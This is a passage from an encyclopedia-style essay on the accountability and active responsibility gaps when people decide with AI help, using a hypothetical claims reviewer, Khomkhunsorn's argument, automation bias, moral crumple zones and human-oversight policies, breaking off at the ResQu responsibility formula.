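# The accountability gap and the active responsibility gap in human-AI decision-making: being to blame without feeling responsible

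## Kinds of responsibility, and how blame and feeling can come apart

The accountability gap and the active responsibility gap are two ethical problems that arise when people make decisions with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), such as when a doctor confirms a suggested diagnosis or an official signs off a benefit decision. If the decision turns out wrong, the person may be open to blame under the law, a contract or professional rules without feeling that the decision was theirs. As some philosophers now use the term, an accountability gap occurs when people do not experience outcomes as their own and so do not answer for them. An active responsibility gap occurs when the people who design, run or use AI do not recognise their obligations, cannot meet them or are not motivated to do so.

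The philosophical debate began with blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn would cause harms nobody could fairly be blamed for, and much of the later debate has been about whether he was right. Tatdanai Khomkhunsorn argued in 2025 that automation leaves blame largely intact and that the real losses are in how people relate to their own decisions. Judging between such views requires distinguishing three senses of "responsibility": what a person is responsible for, what other people hold them responsible for, and what they feel responsible for.

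### The claims reviewer and Hart's four senses

In an invented case, a health insurer uses an AI system to recommend whether to pay for treatments, and a qualified human reviewer must by law sign any denial. One reviewer receives 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day, an average of 72 seconds for each, and signs nearly all of them. The screen shows each recommendation with a short summary. The reviewer can open any patient's full file with one click, but could not read all 400 in the time available. One afternoon the system recommends denying a treatment on the grounds that the patient has not tried a cheaper drug first. Her file contains a letter from her doctor explaining that she did try the drug and that it failed, but the summary omits the letter. The reviewer signs, and the patient goes without treatment and gets worse.

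Whether the reviewer is responsible depends on what "responsible" means. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew the best-known distinctions in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), with a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship with all aboard. As Deborah Johnson explains in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, Hart used the story to separate causal, role, capacity and liability responsibility.

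In the causal sense, objects and forces can be responsible as well as people, as Karin Boxer points out in Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain used this sense in maintaining that winter storms were responsible for the wreck. The reviewer's signature, the system's output, the incomplete summary and the workload all helped to cause the denial. But causing harm does not by itself make someone blameworthy. Johnson gives the example of a driver who runs a stop sign because she is having a heart attack.

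Role responsibility comes with a position, as the captain's duty to his passengers did. Hart was unsure why people call only some duties "responsibilities". His best guess, which Boxer thinks is about right, was that responsibilities are fairly complex duties that need care and attention over a long period. A soldier's duty to present arms on command is too brief and simple to count. The reviewer's official role, protecting patients from wrongful denials, is a responsibility in this sense, but in practice the work consists of 400 small acts, each about as demanding as presenting arms.

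Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand and control one's own conduct, and nothing suggests that the reviewer lacks it. According to Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, the core of Hart's book is that people are answerable for their actions because they can grasp the considerations that bear on those actions and can direct their own behaviour. A person can have both abilities while feeling nothing in particular about the outcome, and this is the first way someone can be to blame without feeling responsible.

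### Culpability and liability

Hart's remaining sense, liability responsibility, covers both law and morality, but the debate about AI needs a finer division. Culpability means being open to justified blame for a wrong because of one's intention, knowledge, control or negligence. Liability means being required by a rule to pay or bear some other sanction.

On Johnson's account, people typically deserve blame when they could understand and control what they did, they did something they were not supposed to do, and that act or omission caused the harm. In her example, a night guard at a bank forgets to check a door and a burglar gets in. The guard is to blame for failing to check, despite not wanting the theft or knowing that the door was open. The reviewer would be culpable in the same way, through negligence. Greenberg's *What Does It Say About Me* describes Hart's view that responsibility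 for negligence depends on whether a person had the capacities of understanding and will needed to do what the law requires.

The reviewer could have opened this file, but it is harder to say whether anyone could reasonably expect them to pick it out of 400 when nothing on the screen marked it as doubtful. If the managers who set the pace knew that it left no time for real checking, much of the blame is theirs.

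Someone can be liable whether or not they are to blame. Under strict liability, Johnson notes, a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. A statute could similarly make the insurer pay for every wrongful denial, however careful its staff. Conversely, a negligent reviewer pays nothing if the patient never appeals, but is just as negligent. A legislature can make someone liable by passing a law, but it cannot make them culpable that way, so a law that guarantees someone will pay does not settle whether anyone deserves blame.

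### Answering for the past and looking after the future

The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), distinguished passive from active responsibility. Passive responsibility concerns what a person must face after something has gone wrong. It includes culpability, liability and accountability, which is the duty to explain and justify one's decisions to others. Bovens later described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If the patient appeals and a panel asks the reviewer why they signed, the panel is the forum.

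In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Gardner (2008) treats the ability to explain one's own actions as the most basic kind of responsibility. He agrees with the philosopher J. R. Lucas that theorists have focused too much on blame, when people often want to know who is responsible just so they can ask that person why they acted. For Gardner, a rational agent can explain an action in two ways. A justification gives reasons that made the act right. An excuse concedes that the act was not right and gives reasons for the fear, anger or confusion behind it. Someone who cites only a cause, such as a gust of wind, describes themselves as an object rather than an agent.

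If the reviewer tells the panel that the system recommended the denial, they may mean that the system is usually right and that relying on it was sensible. That is a justification, though perhaps a poor one. Or they may mean that they signed when the recommendation came up, as they always do, which describes their own role as an automatic step in the process.

Active responsibility looks forward, to the goals a person should promote and the harms they should prevent. *Varieties of responsibility* (Van de Poel and Sand, 2018) examines it in innovators, and its classification includes responsibility as obligation and as virtue. An obligation is something a person ought to see to, and virtue is the capacity and inclination to do so. The reviewer meets the obligation part by recognising that catching wrongful denials is their job as well as the software team's. Virtue requires more, such as opening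 a file that looks odd on a busy afternoon, telling a manager that the summaries leave out doctors' letters, or refusing to sign at that speed. People can suffer for acting this way, and Bovens's book has chapters on resignation, refusal and whistleblowing under active responsibility, according to the contents list from the bookseller Powell's.

Hart also described a responsible person as someone disposed to take duties seriously, think about them and make serious efforts to fulfil them. He treated this as an offshoot of role responsibility, but Boxer argues that it is a separate sense. The two have different opposites, since someone without a role responsibility is non-responsible, while the opposite of a responsible person is an irresponsible one. Only people who have duties can be irresponsible about them, so a reviewer who has stopped caring still has the duty.

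### Four gaps

These distinctions let us ask more exactly which kind of responsibility goes missing with AI, and why. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) answered this in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, which brought the terms "accountability gap" and "active responsibility gap" into the present debate. They argued that the "responsibility gap" is at least four connected problems with different causes, some of which are older than learning machines. Later work still draws on this classification. For example, *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on governing groups of humans and AI agents, cites it as part of the field's background.

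The culpability gap is Matthias's original worry. *Responsibility gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) defines a responsibility gap in general as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that robust intuitions demand. The culpability gap fits this definition well because a harm seems to call for blame that nobody can fairly receive. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a road crash involving an automated driving system. A driver, a carmaker, several software firms, a standards body, a traffic agency and a licensing agency all influence how the car behaves, as do other drivers, whose data the system may learn from. The crash was avoidable, but no single person could have predicted or prevented it, so each has a legitimate excuse. Large bureaucracies have long produced the same result, known as the problem of many hands. With AI, the system's behaviour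 can also change as it learns, and even its designers may not be able to follow its reasoning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that people who can routinely escape blame have less reason to take care, and that victims are less likely to receive compensation.

Their second gap concerns moral accountability, the everyday expectation that people can explain themselves when asked. A doctor who uses a deep-learning system for diagnosis may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for her own conclusion. One cause is that deep learning is opaque. Another is that firms, for commercial reasons, often keep secret even the parts of a system that their engineers understand. A long chain of decisions also makes it hard for anyone involved to see whose reasoning produced the result.

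Public accountability is the same duty applied to officials, and here the main cause of the gap is organisational. Case managers who met citizens face to face used to have wide discretion. Digital systems have moved much of it to the programmers who turn legislation into software and the analysts who handle the data. Their work is mostly out of public view, and governments often outsource it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite private contractors for the welfare systems of some US states, who could not or would not explain why their software had made mistakes.

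The active responsibility gap has two parts, based on work by van de Poel and Sand. Some people do not recognize their obligation. A manager at an IT company may sincerely believe that her products benefit the public and that limiting their harm to privacy or well-being is not her job. Others recognize their obligation but cannot meet it, like soldiers who know they must use a new AI weapon lawfully but lack the training, or the strength to resist pressure from superiors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci knew of no earlier work that addressed this gap as such.

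### Two meanings of "accountability gap"

In both of the accountability gaps in that classification, people cannot give or obtain an explanation. Khomkhunsorn later uses the term for cases where people do not experience the outcome as their own. Suppose the claims reviewer's insurer buys a fully transparent system that lists every reason for each recommendation. The reviewer can now give the patient those reasons, but may still not regard the decision as their own. Another reviewer, working with an opaque system, might regard every signature as a personal decision but be unable to say why the system scored the claim as it did. Better explanations would help this second reviewer, but might not make the first feel any more responsible.

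The newer use does have roots in the older one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that answering for one's actions helps people to see events as connected to their own reasoning, and so supports their sense of agency and responsibility. In their example of the doctor, they worry about a loss of willingness to discuss one's role as well as a loss of capacity. Bovens's definitions differ on whether the actor must feel the obligation to explain and justify. In the 2007 wording that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote, the actor "has an obligation"; in *Public Accountability*, Bovens writes that the actor "feels an obligation". An appeals panel can question a reviewer who has the obligation but does not feel it, though it will probably get a worse answer. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates accountability as a mechanism from accountability as a virtue of officials and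 organisations. The panel is a mechanism, and an insurer can set one up without making its reviewers more willing to answer.

### What felt responsibility is

Felt responsibility is a person's sense that an outcome is theirs to answer for. It often goes with felt ownership, the experience of a decision as one's own and connected to one's reasons. Similar states are easy to confuse with felt responsibility, and a study that measures one of them may not have measured felt responsibility itself.

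Guilt is narrower than a feeling of responsibility because it is painful and concerns a wrong. People can also feel responsible for a success, for a patient whose treatment has not yet begun, or for a sound decision that ended badly.

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing and controlling an event through one's own action. Psychologists often measure it indirectly, through the perceived shortening of the time between an action and its effect. The reviewer may fully feel this when closing the claim and still regard the denial as the insurer's responsibility. A head nurse may feel responsible for a colleague's mistake even though she was at home asleep and has no sense of having caused it.

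Feeling responsible can also be confused with a belief about who is to blame. If asked who is at fault for the denial, the reviewer might immediately say that they are, since their name is on the form, but mean it as a fact about the insurer's procedures. A careful driver who hits a child who has run into the road may be certain that nobody is to blame and still feel responsible for years. A survey that asks "How responsible are you for this decision?" can measure the belief, the feeling or a mixture, which affects how much can be concluded from the answers.

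Whether a person is culpable depends on their conduct and capacity, and whether they feel responsible depends on their experience, so all four combinations are possible. The table gives a version of the claims reviewer's case for each, with the one in which a person is to blame without feeling responsible in bold.

| | Feels responsible | Does not feel responsible |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to justified blame** | The reviewer had time to open the file and did not. On learning of the letter, they contact the patient and ask for the denial to be reversed. | **The reviewer had time to open the file and did not. On learning of the letter, they regard the denial as the system's mistake.** |
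| **Not open to justified blame** | The reviewer read the whole file, but the doctor's office had never sent the letter. They still feel that the denial is theirs to put right. | The software attached the reviewer's signature without showing them the claim. They regard the denial as none of their doing. |

The table leaves out what other people think. A panel may wrongly blame the reviewer in the bottom row or wrongly excuse the one in the top row. The table also simplifies the original case, in which the reviewer could have opened this file but not all 400. If being able to open this file was enough of an opportunity to check it, the reviewer belongs in the bold cell, where not feeling responsible is a failing. If the workload removed any real chance to check, the reviewer belongs in the cell below and is right not to feel responsible.

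## The view that missing felt responsibility is the real gap

A claims reviewer who had time to open a patient's file, did not open it and still regards the wrongful denial as the system's mistake deserves some blame. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that blaming such people leaves the larger problem untouched. In his view, what AI threatens is people's sense that the decisions they make with it are their own. His argument has five premises and a conclusion:

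1. To be to blame for a harm done with AI, a person needs only weak control over the system, such as the power to design it, supervise it or stop it.
2. People keep weak control over the AI systems they use, so when a harm calls for blame it is possible in principle to find a human who deserves it.
3. Accountability presupposes a person who can reason about what they did and who experiences it as their own.
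4. Active responsibility presupposes a virtue as well as obligations, namely a readiness to step in when something needs doing and to answer for the results.
5. Long work with reliable AI weakens both the experience of ownership and the virtue.
6. Therefore gaps in accountability and active responsibility can open even where someone deserves blame.

Khomkhunsorn adds that rules alone cannot close these gaps, because a law that assigns blame to a person cannot make that person feel responsible.

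### Why weak control is enough for blame

Matthias argued that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to take responsibility for what it does. Khomkhunsorn replies that this sets the standard of control too high. He borrows a distinction between strong (full and direct) control and weak (partial or indirect) control from the philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler. Strong control is sufficient for responsibility, but he thinks it is not necessary. The claims reviewer cannot change how the system assesses a claim but can refuse to sign. The managers can slow the pace, and the developers can make the summaries include doctors' letters.

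Khomkhunsorn supports this with the idea of meaningful human control, a design standard that treats people, software and institutions as a single decision-making system. People can hand tasks to a machine and still control the system, as long as the whole system responds to their moral reasons. He infers that if such a system causes morally unacceptable harm, somebody designed, supervised or used it badly.

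A person can also be to blame for harm because of an earlier choice. Khomkhunsorn contrasts two drivers who each kill a pedestrian. The first is not to blame because someone secretly drugged his drink. The second chose to drink alcohol. He had no more control than the first at the moment of the crash, but he is to blame because he could foresee the danger when he drank. Khomkhunsorn thinks that people who deploy self-driving cars or autonomous weapons can likewise foresee a risk to life, so he says little more about whether they know enough to deserve blame.

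Khomkhunsorn argues that if nobody intended a harm, nobody was negligent or reckless, and the accident was beyond the relevant person's control, then nobody is to blame and no culprit is missing. He therefore divides the supposed culpability gap into harms that are nobody's fault and harms for which some human is at fault.

Critics contest this division, and Khomkhunsorn claims only that it works in principle. He leaves open how to tell a blameless harm from a negligent one, and how to share blame among the many people who build and use a system. The wronged patient might therefore never learn whether the reviewer, the managers or the developers were at fault. Khomkhunsorn's conclusion about accountability does not depend on the answers, because it requires only that some people are to blame and do not feel responsible. The reviewer who had time to open the file would be one of them.

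### Gardner's basic responsibility

Khomkhunsorn takes his account of accountability from Gardner, who distinguished basic from consequential responsibility. Basic responsibility is the ability to offer justifications and excuses. Consequential responsibility means having to bear the unwelcome moral or legal consequences of a wrong, such as punishment or a duty to compensate.

In *The Mark of Responsibility*, Gardner gives two explanations of why people who have done wrong look for justifications and excuses. The one he calls Hobbesian is that they want to escape the consequences. The one he calls Aristotelian, which he thinks is deeper, is that rational beings cannot help wanting their lives to make sense in terms of reasons.

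His favourite illustration comes from English murder trials in the early 1990s of women who had killed abusive partners. Some could have pleaded diminished responsibility, using psychiatric evidence that years of abuse had left them with a disorder. Campaigners wanted them to plead provocation, which was harder to argue because it required showing that their anger was reasonable. Either plea, if successful, would reduce murder to manslaughter, so a defendant who cared only about the verdict would choose the easier one. Gardner argues that the campaigners preferred provocation because it let a woman give reasons for what she felt, whereas diminished responsibility presented her as someone who could not explain herself rationally.

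Khomkhunsorn concludes that accountability is valuable in itself, whether or not it builds trust or deters carelessness. People develop their sense of being moral agents by answering for what they do. He then adds his own condition, that the person feels a "sense of ownership" of the action. In support, he cites the philosopher John Searle's remark that people consciously experience acting on reasons.

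Gardner's definition has no such condition. He treats basic responsibility as an ability, which nobody can confer by rule or give up by choice. He allows that people can be basically responsible for things they hardly did. If A hits B, and B falls and knocks C over, it makes sense to ask B why he did not shout a warning, provided that a warning could have prevented the collision. The claims reviewer's signature may have been close to a reflex, but opening the file would have prevented the denial. The reviewer can therefore be basically responsible for failing to prevent it, whatever they felt at the time.

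### Williams and the readiness to step in

Khomkhunsorn's account of active responsibility draws on van de Poel and Sand's distinction between obligation and virtue, and on the philosopher Garrath Williams. In *Responsibility as a Virtue* (2008), Williams argues that modern liberal societies especially need this virtue. Their institutions specify many of each person's responsibilities, but also depend on responsible people to sustain them and address their failings.

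A list of duties may not be enough. At the insurer, the software team might assume that reviewers read the files, while the reviewers assume that the summaries are complete. Everyone could then do their assigned job without noticing that doctors' letters are missing. Khomkhunsorn thinks such gaps arise even in well-organised projects, because circumstances change and people fail to do their part. A person with the virtue of responsibility deals with the problem even if it falls outside their role.

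In his account, the virtue also has a backward-looking side. After a mistake, the responsible person acknowledges that others have a moral right to hold them to account. He uses this acknowledgment to connect the two gaps. A reviewer who does not see the denial as their own decision is also unlikely to see that the patient could rightly resent them for it, and so has less reason to prevent another mistake.

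### How AI might weaken the sense of responsibility

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking and judgment, has the firmest experimental support of the mechanisms Khomkhunsorn cites. A related attitude, automation complacency, is the belief that a system is reliable enough to run without close attention. Both can develop when a system performs well. If it is nearly always right, checking it rarely turns up an error, so users check less and become worse at noticing the errors that remain. Khomkhunsorn quotes a study of a fatal Tesla crash as concluding that automation is most dangerous when it works reliably most of the time.

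Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes a 1999 experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues. Participants monitored a set of gauges while also doing a tracking task, with help from an automated aid that sometimes gave wrong instructions. Of the 40 participants, 39 made errors by following such instructions, even though there was contrary evidence and they could have checked. This is strong evidence of over-reliance, but it doesn't show how responsible the participants felt, and some may have blamed themselves entirely.

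Khomkhunsorn uses another claim by Cummings to link over-reliance to a loss of felt responsibility: users can come to see the automation as in charge. The reviewer would first treat the output as advice, then as the decision, and would finally see their own part as passing it on. Any error would then seem to be the machine's. Cummings thinks the danger is greater when people perceive the interface as a legitimate authority.

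She finds some support in research on social loafing, which shows that people feel less responsible for a task when they work in a group than when they work alone. She thinks a computer probably becomes another group member that people can shift responsibility to. But the research she cites was on groups of people, and she says that whether it extends to computers needs much more study.

#### The moral buffer

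Cummings's best-known idea is the moral buffer, an artefact or process, such as a screen or an automated recommendation, that lets users distance themselves morally from what they do. The interface removes the sight and sound of the person affected, so the user knows that harm may follow but feels little emotion about it. The claims reviewer, for example, sees a short summary on a screen and never meets the patient. An automated recommendation then makes it less clear whose act it was.

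The idea of a moral buffer overlaps with what the psychologist Albert Bandura called moral disengagement, in which people switch off their self-criticism in order to do something reprehensible. A moral buffer is a feature of the situation and requires no such motive, but Cummings thinks it can make moral disengagement easier.

Her evidence for the effect of distance comes mostly from settings without computers. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an authority figure told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. According to Cummings, 70% refused when they could see the victim, compared with 35% when the victim was out of contact. She also cites the military historian Dave Grossman, who found that soldiers become less resistant to killing as their distance from the enemy grows. Both comparisons concern what people were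 willing to do, and neither involved automated advice. Applying them to decision software is an argument by analogy, and it fits a missile operator better than a doctor who uses a diagnostic system with the patient in the room.

Cummings's military cases are also open to simpler explanations. During the war in Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training. Under those conditions, operators who felt fully responsible could make the same mistake.

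#### Opacity and the loss of reasons

Opacity could also weaken ownership. If owning a decision means connecting it to one's own reasons, a doctor who cannot say why a system reached its diagnosis has little to connect her decision to. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that opacity makes people less able to understand and reflect on their own behaviour. The opacity of deep learning is well established, but its effect on felt ownership is a philosophical inference. The doctor may still have good reasons for trusting the system, such as its record on similar patients, and she can own the decision to rely on it without being able to explain its calculations. Khomkhunsorn lists opacity among the causes of the accountability gap but says that the psychological causes concern him more.

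#### Moral deskilling

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of use, as when a navigator who always follows a satellite system forgets how to read a chart. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2014 that moral abilities can fade in the same way. As Khomkhunsorn presents her argument, people acquire moral skills by repeatedly acting in situations that call for them, under suitable conditions. If a machine takes over those situations, people lose the practice. Vallor's examples include robot caregivers, which may make people less attentive to those who need care, and autonomous weapons, which may make soldiers less sensitive to what matters morally on a battlefield.

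Khomkhunsorn extends this to accountability and active responsibility, which he regards as moral skills in themselves. A reviewer who once had to write out the reasons for each denial practised giving reasons every day. Without that practice, a reviewer who only signs denials may, after some years, be worse at explaining a decision and slower to notice that one needs explaining.

Khomkhunsorn expects this loss of skill but cites no study that followed people's moral skills over years of using AI. Having reviewers go back to paper files and meetings with patients could help to distinguish this explanation from the moral buffer. If the interface creates the distance, they should soon feel responsible again. If they have lost a skill, the trouble should persist until they relearn it.

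#### Disengagement

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh offers the most general account. In 2013, writing about combat drones, he called fighting through a display "screenfighting." In Khomkhunsorn's summary, the operator becomes less aware of the opponent's bodily presence and, with it, of the moral weight of killing. In a later article on self-driving cars, Coeckelbergh concluded that "a failure to act responsibly is a failure to engage," because responsibility requires engagement with other people and one's surroundings.

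Khomkhunsorn builds on this and describes what he calls the problem of disengagement. As AI becomes more reliable and seems more authoritative, people take a less active part in the work, which weakens their sense of ownership and their ability to give reasons for what they do. Coeckelbergh's claim is a philosophical one about what responsible action consists in. Whether a particular system makes its users disengage is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between a driver with nothing to do and a radiologist who compares her own reading with the machine's.

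The data Khomkhunsorn draws on show most clearly that people check machines too little. It is plausible that they also stop feeling responsible, but he supports this mainly with argument and Cummings's cautious predictions.

### Does accountability require feeling responsible?

Even if the mechanisms work as Khomkhunsorn describes and the reviewer feels nothing about the denial, the appeals panel still has a right to an explanation. Gardner (2011) helps to show why in *Relations of Responsibility*, a reply to the legal philosopher Antony Duff. He points out that nobody can owe someone an ability, but people can owe it to someone to use an ability they have. The reviewer is able to explain the denial, and if the panel has a right to hear the explanation, the reviewer has a duty to give it. Neither condition requires the reviewer to feel responsible. A duty to explain can also arise from the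 wrong itself, as Gardner notes in his essay on Hart and Feinberg.

People who don't feel responsible can still have a duty to answer for a decision, so the claim that accountability requires feeling responsible must mean something else. It could be a definition, a claim about what it takes to accept accountability, or a causal claim about behaviour.

Khomkhunsorn sometimes seems to make felt responsibility part of the definition of accountability. In a footnote he describes accountability as people experiencing an action as theirs "and then" being obligated to explain it. Elsewhere he gives what he calls the generally accepted sense, an obligation to explain oneself when questioned, which does not require that experience. If the experience is part of the definition, its absence creates an accountability gap by stipulation, which gives no reason to worry about the gap. Taken literally, the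 footnote would also mean, oddly, that the less a reviewer cared about patients, the less the reviewer would have to explain to them.

Other passages support a claim about acceptance. Khomkhunsorn says that accountability is at its core something people take up for themselves, whether or not others demand it, and that disengagement damages the conditions for exercising or taking responsibility, "though not necessarily for holding it". On this interpretation, the reviewer still has the duty but does not accept it. They may send the panel a correct explanation, and even a letter of apology, while privately regarding both as paperwork about someone else's mistake.

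This claim is more plausible, because a sincere apology does seem to require that people see the wrong as in some way theirs. But it is less clear that they must experience the original decision as their own. A new hospital director may answer fully for a faulty system that her predecessor bought. She feels responsible for explaining the harm and putting it right, without feeling that the decision to buy the system was hers. Another professional might accept the same duty as a matter of judgment, with no particular feeling. Accepting accountability seems to require recognising that one has something to answer for, which is less than Khomkhunsorn's sense of ownership.

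Gardner's account also makes it hard to explain how the willingness to answer could disappear. He calls basic responsibility an ability that is also a propensity, because people who can explain themselves cannot help wanting to. If he is right, reviewers who can still reason still have that wish, but AI might give them a convenient way to act against it. A reviewer who fears dismissal can say that the system made the decision while privately regarding it as their own. In *The Mark of Responsibility*, Gardner warns that severe penalties can push defendants into denying their basic responsibility in this way, so what people tell a panel may be poor evidence of what they feel.

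The causal claim is that people who feel less responsible check less, explain less and do less to prevent harm. Unlike a definition, this claim could be false. Testing it would require measuring both the feeling and the conduct, but the automation-bias experiment measured only the conduct.

Different parts of Khomkhunsorn's conclusion depend on different versions of the claim. He needs the claim about acceptance to show that people can be to blame and yet fail to take up their accountability. He also needs a reason why this failure matters if he is to show that it is more pressing than any gap in blame. The causal claim would provide one if missing feelings lead to more wrongful denials. The value he finds in answering for oneself could provide another, even if conduct stayed the same, but it would be harder to weigh against the injuries and deaths discussed in debates about blame.

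Khomkhunsorn's accountability gap also differs in kind from a culpability gap, because someone has a duty to answer but does not take it up. Da Silva's definition would not count this as a gap, because the duty is easy to assign under theories of responsibility.

### A duty that nobody takes up

Khomkhunsorn could accept all of this and reply that a duty still exists when nobody takes it up, but is then of little use. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that exchanging questions and reasons helps people find out why things happened, builds trust between them and makes them more aware of how their actions affect others. A duty to answer does not by itself produce these benefits. If the reviewer tells the panel only that the recommendation came up and they signed it, the patient learns how the denial happened but gets no reason for it. The reviewer may have no reason to give, because they never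 thought about the claim.

A panel can partly address this by demanding records, questioning the reviewer closely and penalising evasive answers. Gardner argues that one purpose of legal penalties is to pressure people to give decent accounts of themselves in public. But a panel can examine only the cases that reach it. Most of the reviewer's 400 daily signatures will never lead to an appeal, and whether the reviewer takes care over them depends largely on the reviewer.

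The reply is even stronger for active responsibility, where often nobody is asking. An insurer can order its reviewers to open every file the system marks as doubtful, but it cannot write a specific rule for a fault nobody has noticed, such as the missing letters. Williams's point about institutions applies here, because somebody has to care enough to look for failings the rules do not cover.

This makes a good case that people's failure to take up duties is a serious problem, and that settling who is to blame does not solve it. It does not establish that they fail to do so because they don't feel responsible. Someone may read files carefully out of habit, professional pride or fear of an audit, and a reviewer with 72 seconds for each claim may feel responsible for all of them and still miss the letter. Cummings reports a later flight-simulation experiment, published by Skitka and colleagues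 in 2000, in which participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer automation-bias errors and performed better overall. Cummings does not say whether this outside demand improved their conduct by making them feel more responsible.

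## The view that people rightly feel less responsible and are wrongly blamed

Khomkhunsorn treats a weak feeling of responsibility as a loss. A rival view is that the feeling can be accurate. If the claims reviewer had no real chance of catching the wrongful denial, they are right to feel little responsibility for it, and the fault lies in the rule that assigns them the blame. Persuading them to feel more responsible would give them misplaced guilt on top of unfair blame.

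Khomkhunsorn holds that the reviewer's control, though weak, is enough to justify blame. His opponents reply that control can be so weak that blaming the reviewer mainly protects those who built the system and decided how to use it.

### The moral crumple zone

The crumple zone of a car protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applied the image to the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when an automated system fails despite having had only limited control over it. Blaming the operator protects the technology.

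One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots also lost the automatic protection that normally prevents a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, probably in panic, although getting out of a stall requires pushing it down. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. Once the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot correctly began to lower the nose, the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

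French investigators listed several causes, including the feedback from the aircraft's systems, the pilots' training and their response. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN did not mention until the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane.

Elish argues that existing rules made this treatment likely. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Under the certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If a handover goes badly, the machine has not failed by that standard, so only the pilot is left to blame. Yet two of the three pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft where the crew mainly monitors the automation,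 so they had little practice at taking over when it stopped.

Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to react and that recovery should have been fairly simple, but she objects that they received blame out of proportion to their control. A French court has since gone further. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible". A lower court had acquitted them in 2023, but the appeal court's presiding judge said it had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal.

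Blame can therefore move away from operators, though here it took 17 years. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose. By then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer, and newspapers blamed the computer.

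The crash of Flight 447 is evidence only about blame, because the pilots died and nobody can say how responsible they felt. Elish worries that people may feel too responsible. Those who believe that an accident was their fault may not use their legal rights against the company that made the machine.

### Oversight rules that ask for too much

Lawmakers can create the same mismatch before any accident happens. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand that human involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

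Most of the evidence he reviews suggests otherwise. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust wrong recommendations more. Freedom to disagree does not guarantee better decisions. US judges frequently overrule algorithms that recommend releasing a defendant, which raises detention rates. The task is also awkward, since an agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

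If people cannot do the job of checking an algorithm, a rule that assigns it to them mostly affects who gets the blame. An agency can promote an algorithm as better than human judgment and, when critics object, point to the human who checks it. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. It also defended the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that staff must review.

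Green's main example of blame moving downwards comes from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced an incorrect match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, which the chief called "sloppy". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concludes that the chief and the companies, who chose to put such a system into use, were more responsible than the officers.

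He also grants that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. An error rate of 96% is a reason for a police chief not to use a system, and equally a reason for a detective who knows about it not to trust a match. The chief can deserve a great deal of blame without the detective deserving any less. The Detroit case is better evidence that leaders escaped blame they deserved than that the officers were wrongly blamed.

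Green would put the burden on institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, provide evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm as planned, and get approval after a public review. Under the same rule, the health insurer would have had to show that reviewers can catch errors at 72 seconds a claim before asking them to sign.

### Measuring a person's influence

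Elish and Green argue that operators often have little influence, but they do not measure it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to do so. Their model concerns causal responsibility, a person's actual contribution to outcomes. It relies on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, written *H*. The entropy of a decision is zero if the decision is always the same, and it rises as the decision becomes harder to predict. The general formula is:

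$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y_1 \ldots Y_m, Y_a, Y_s)}{H(Z)}$$

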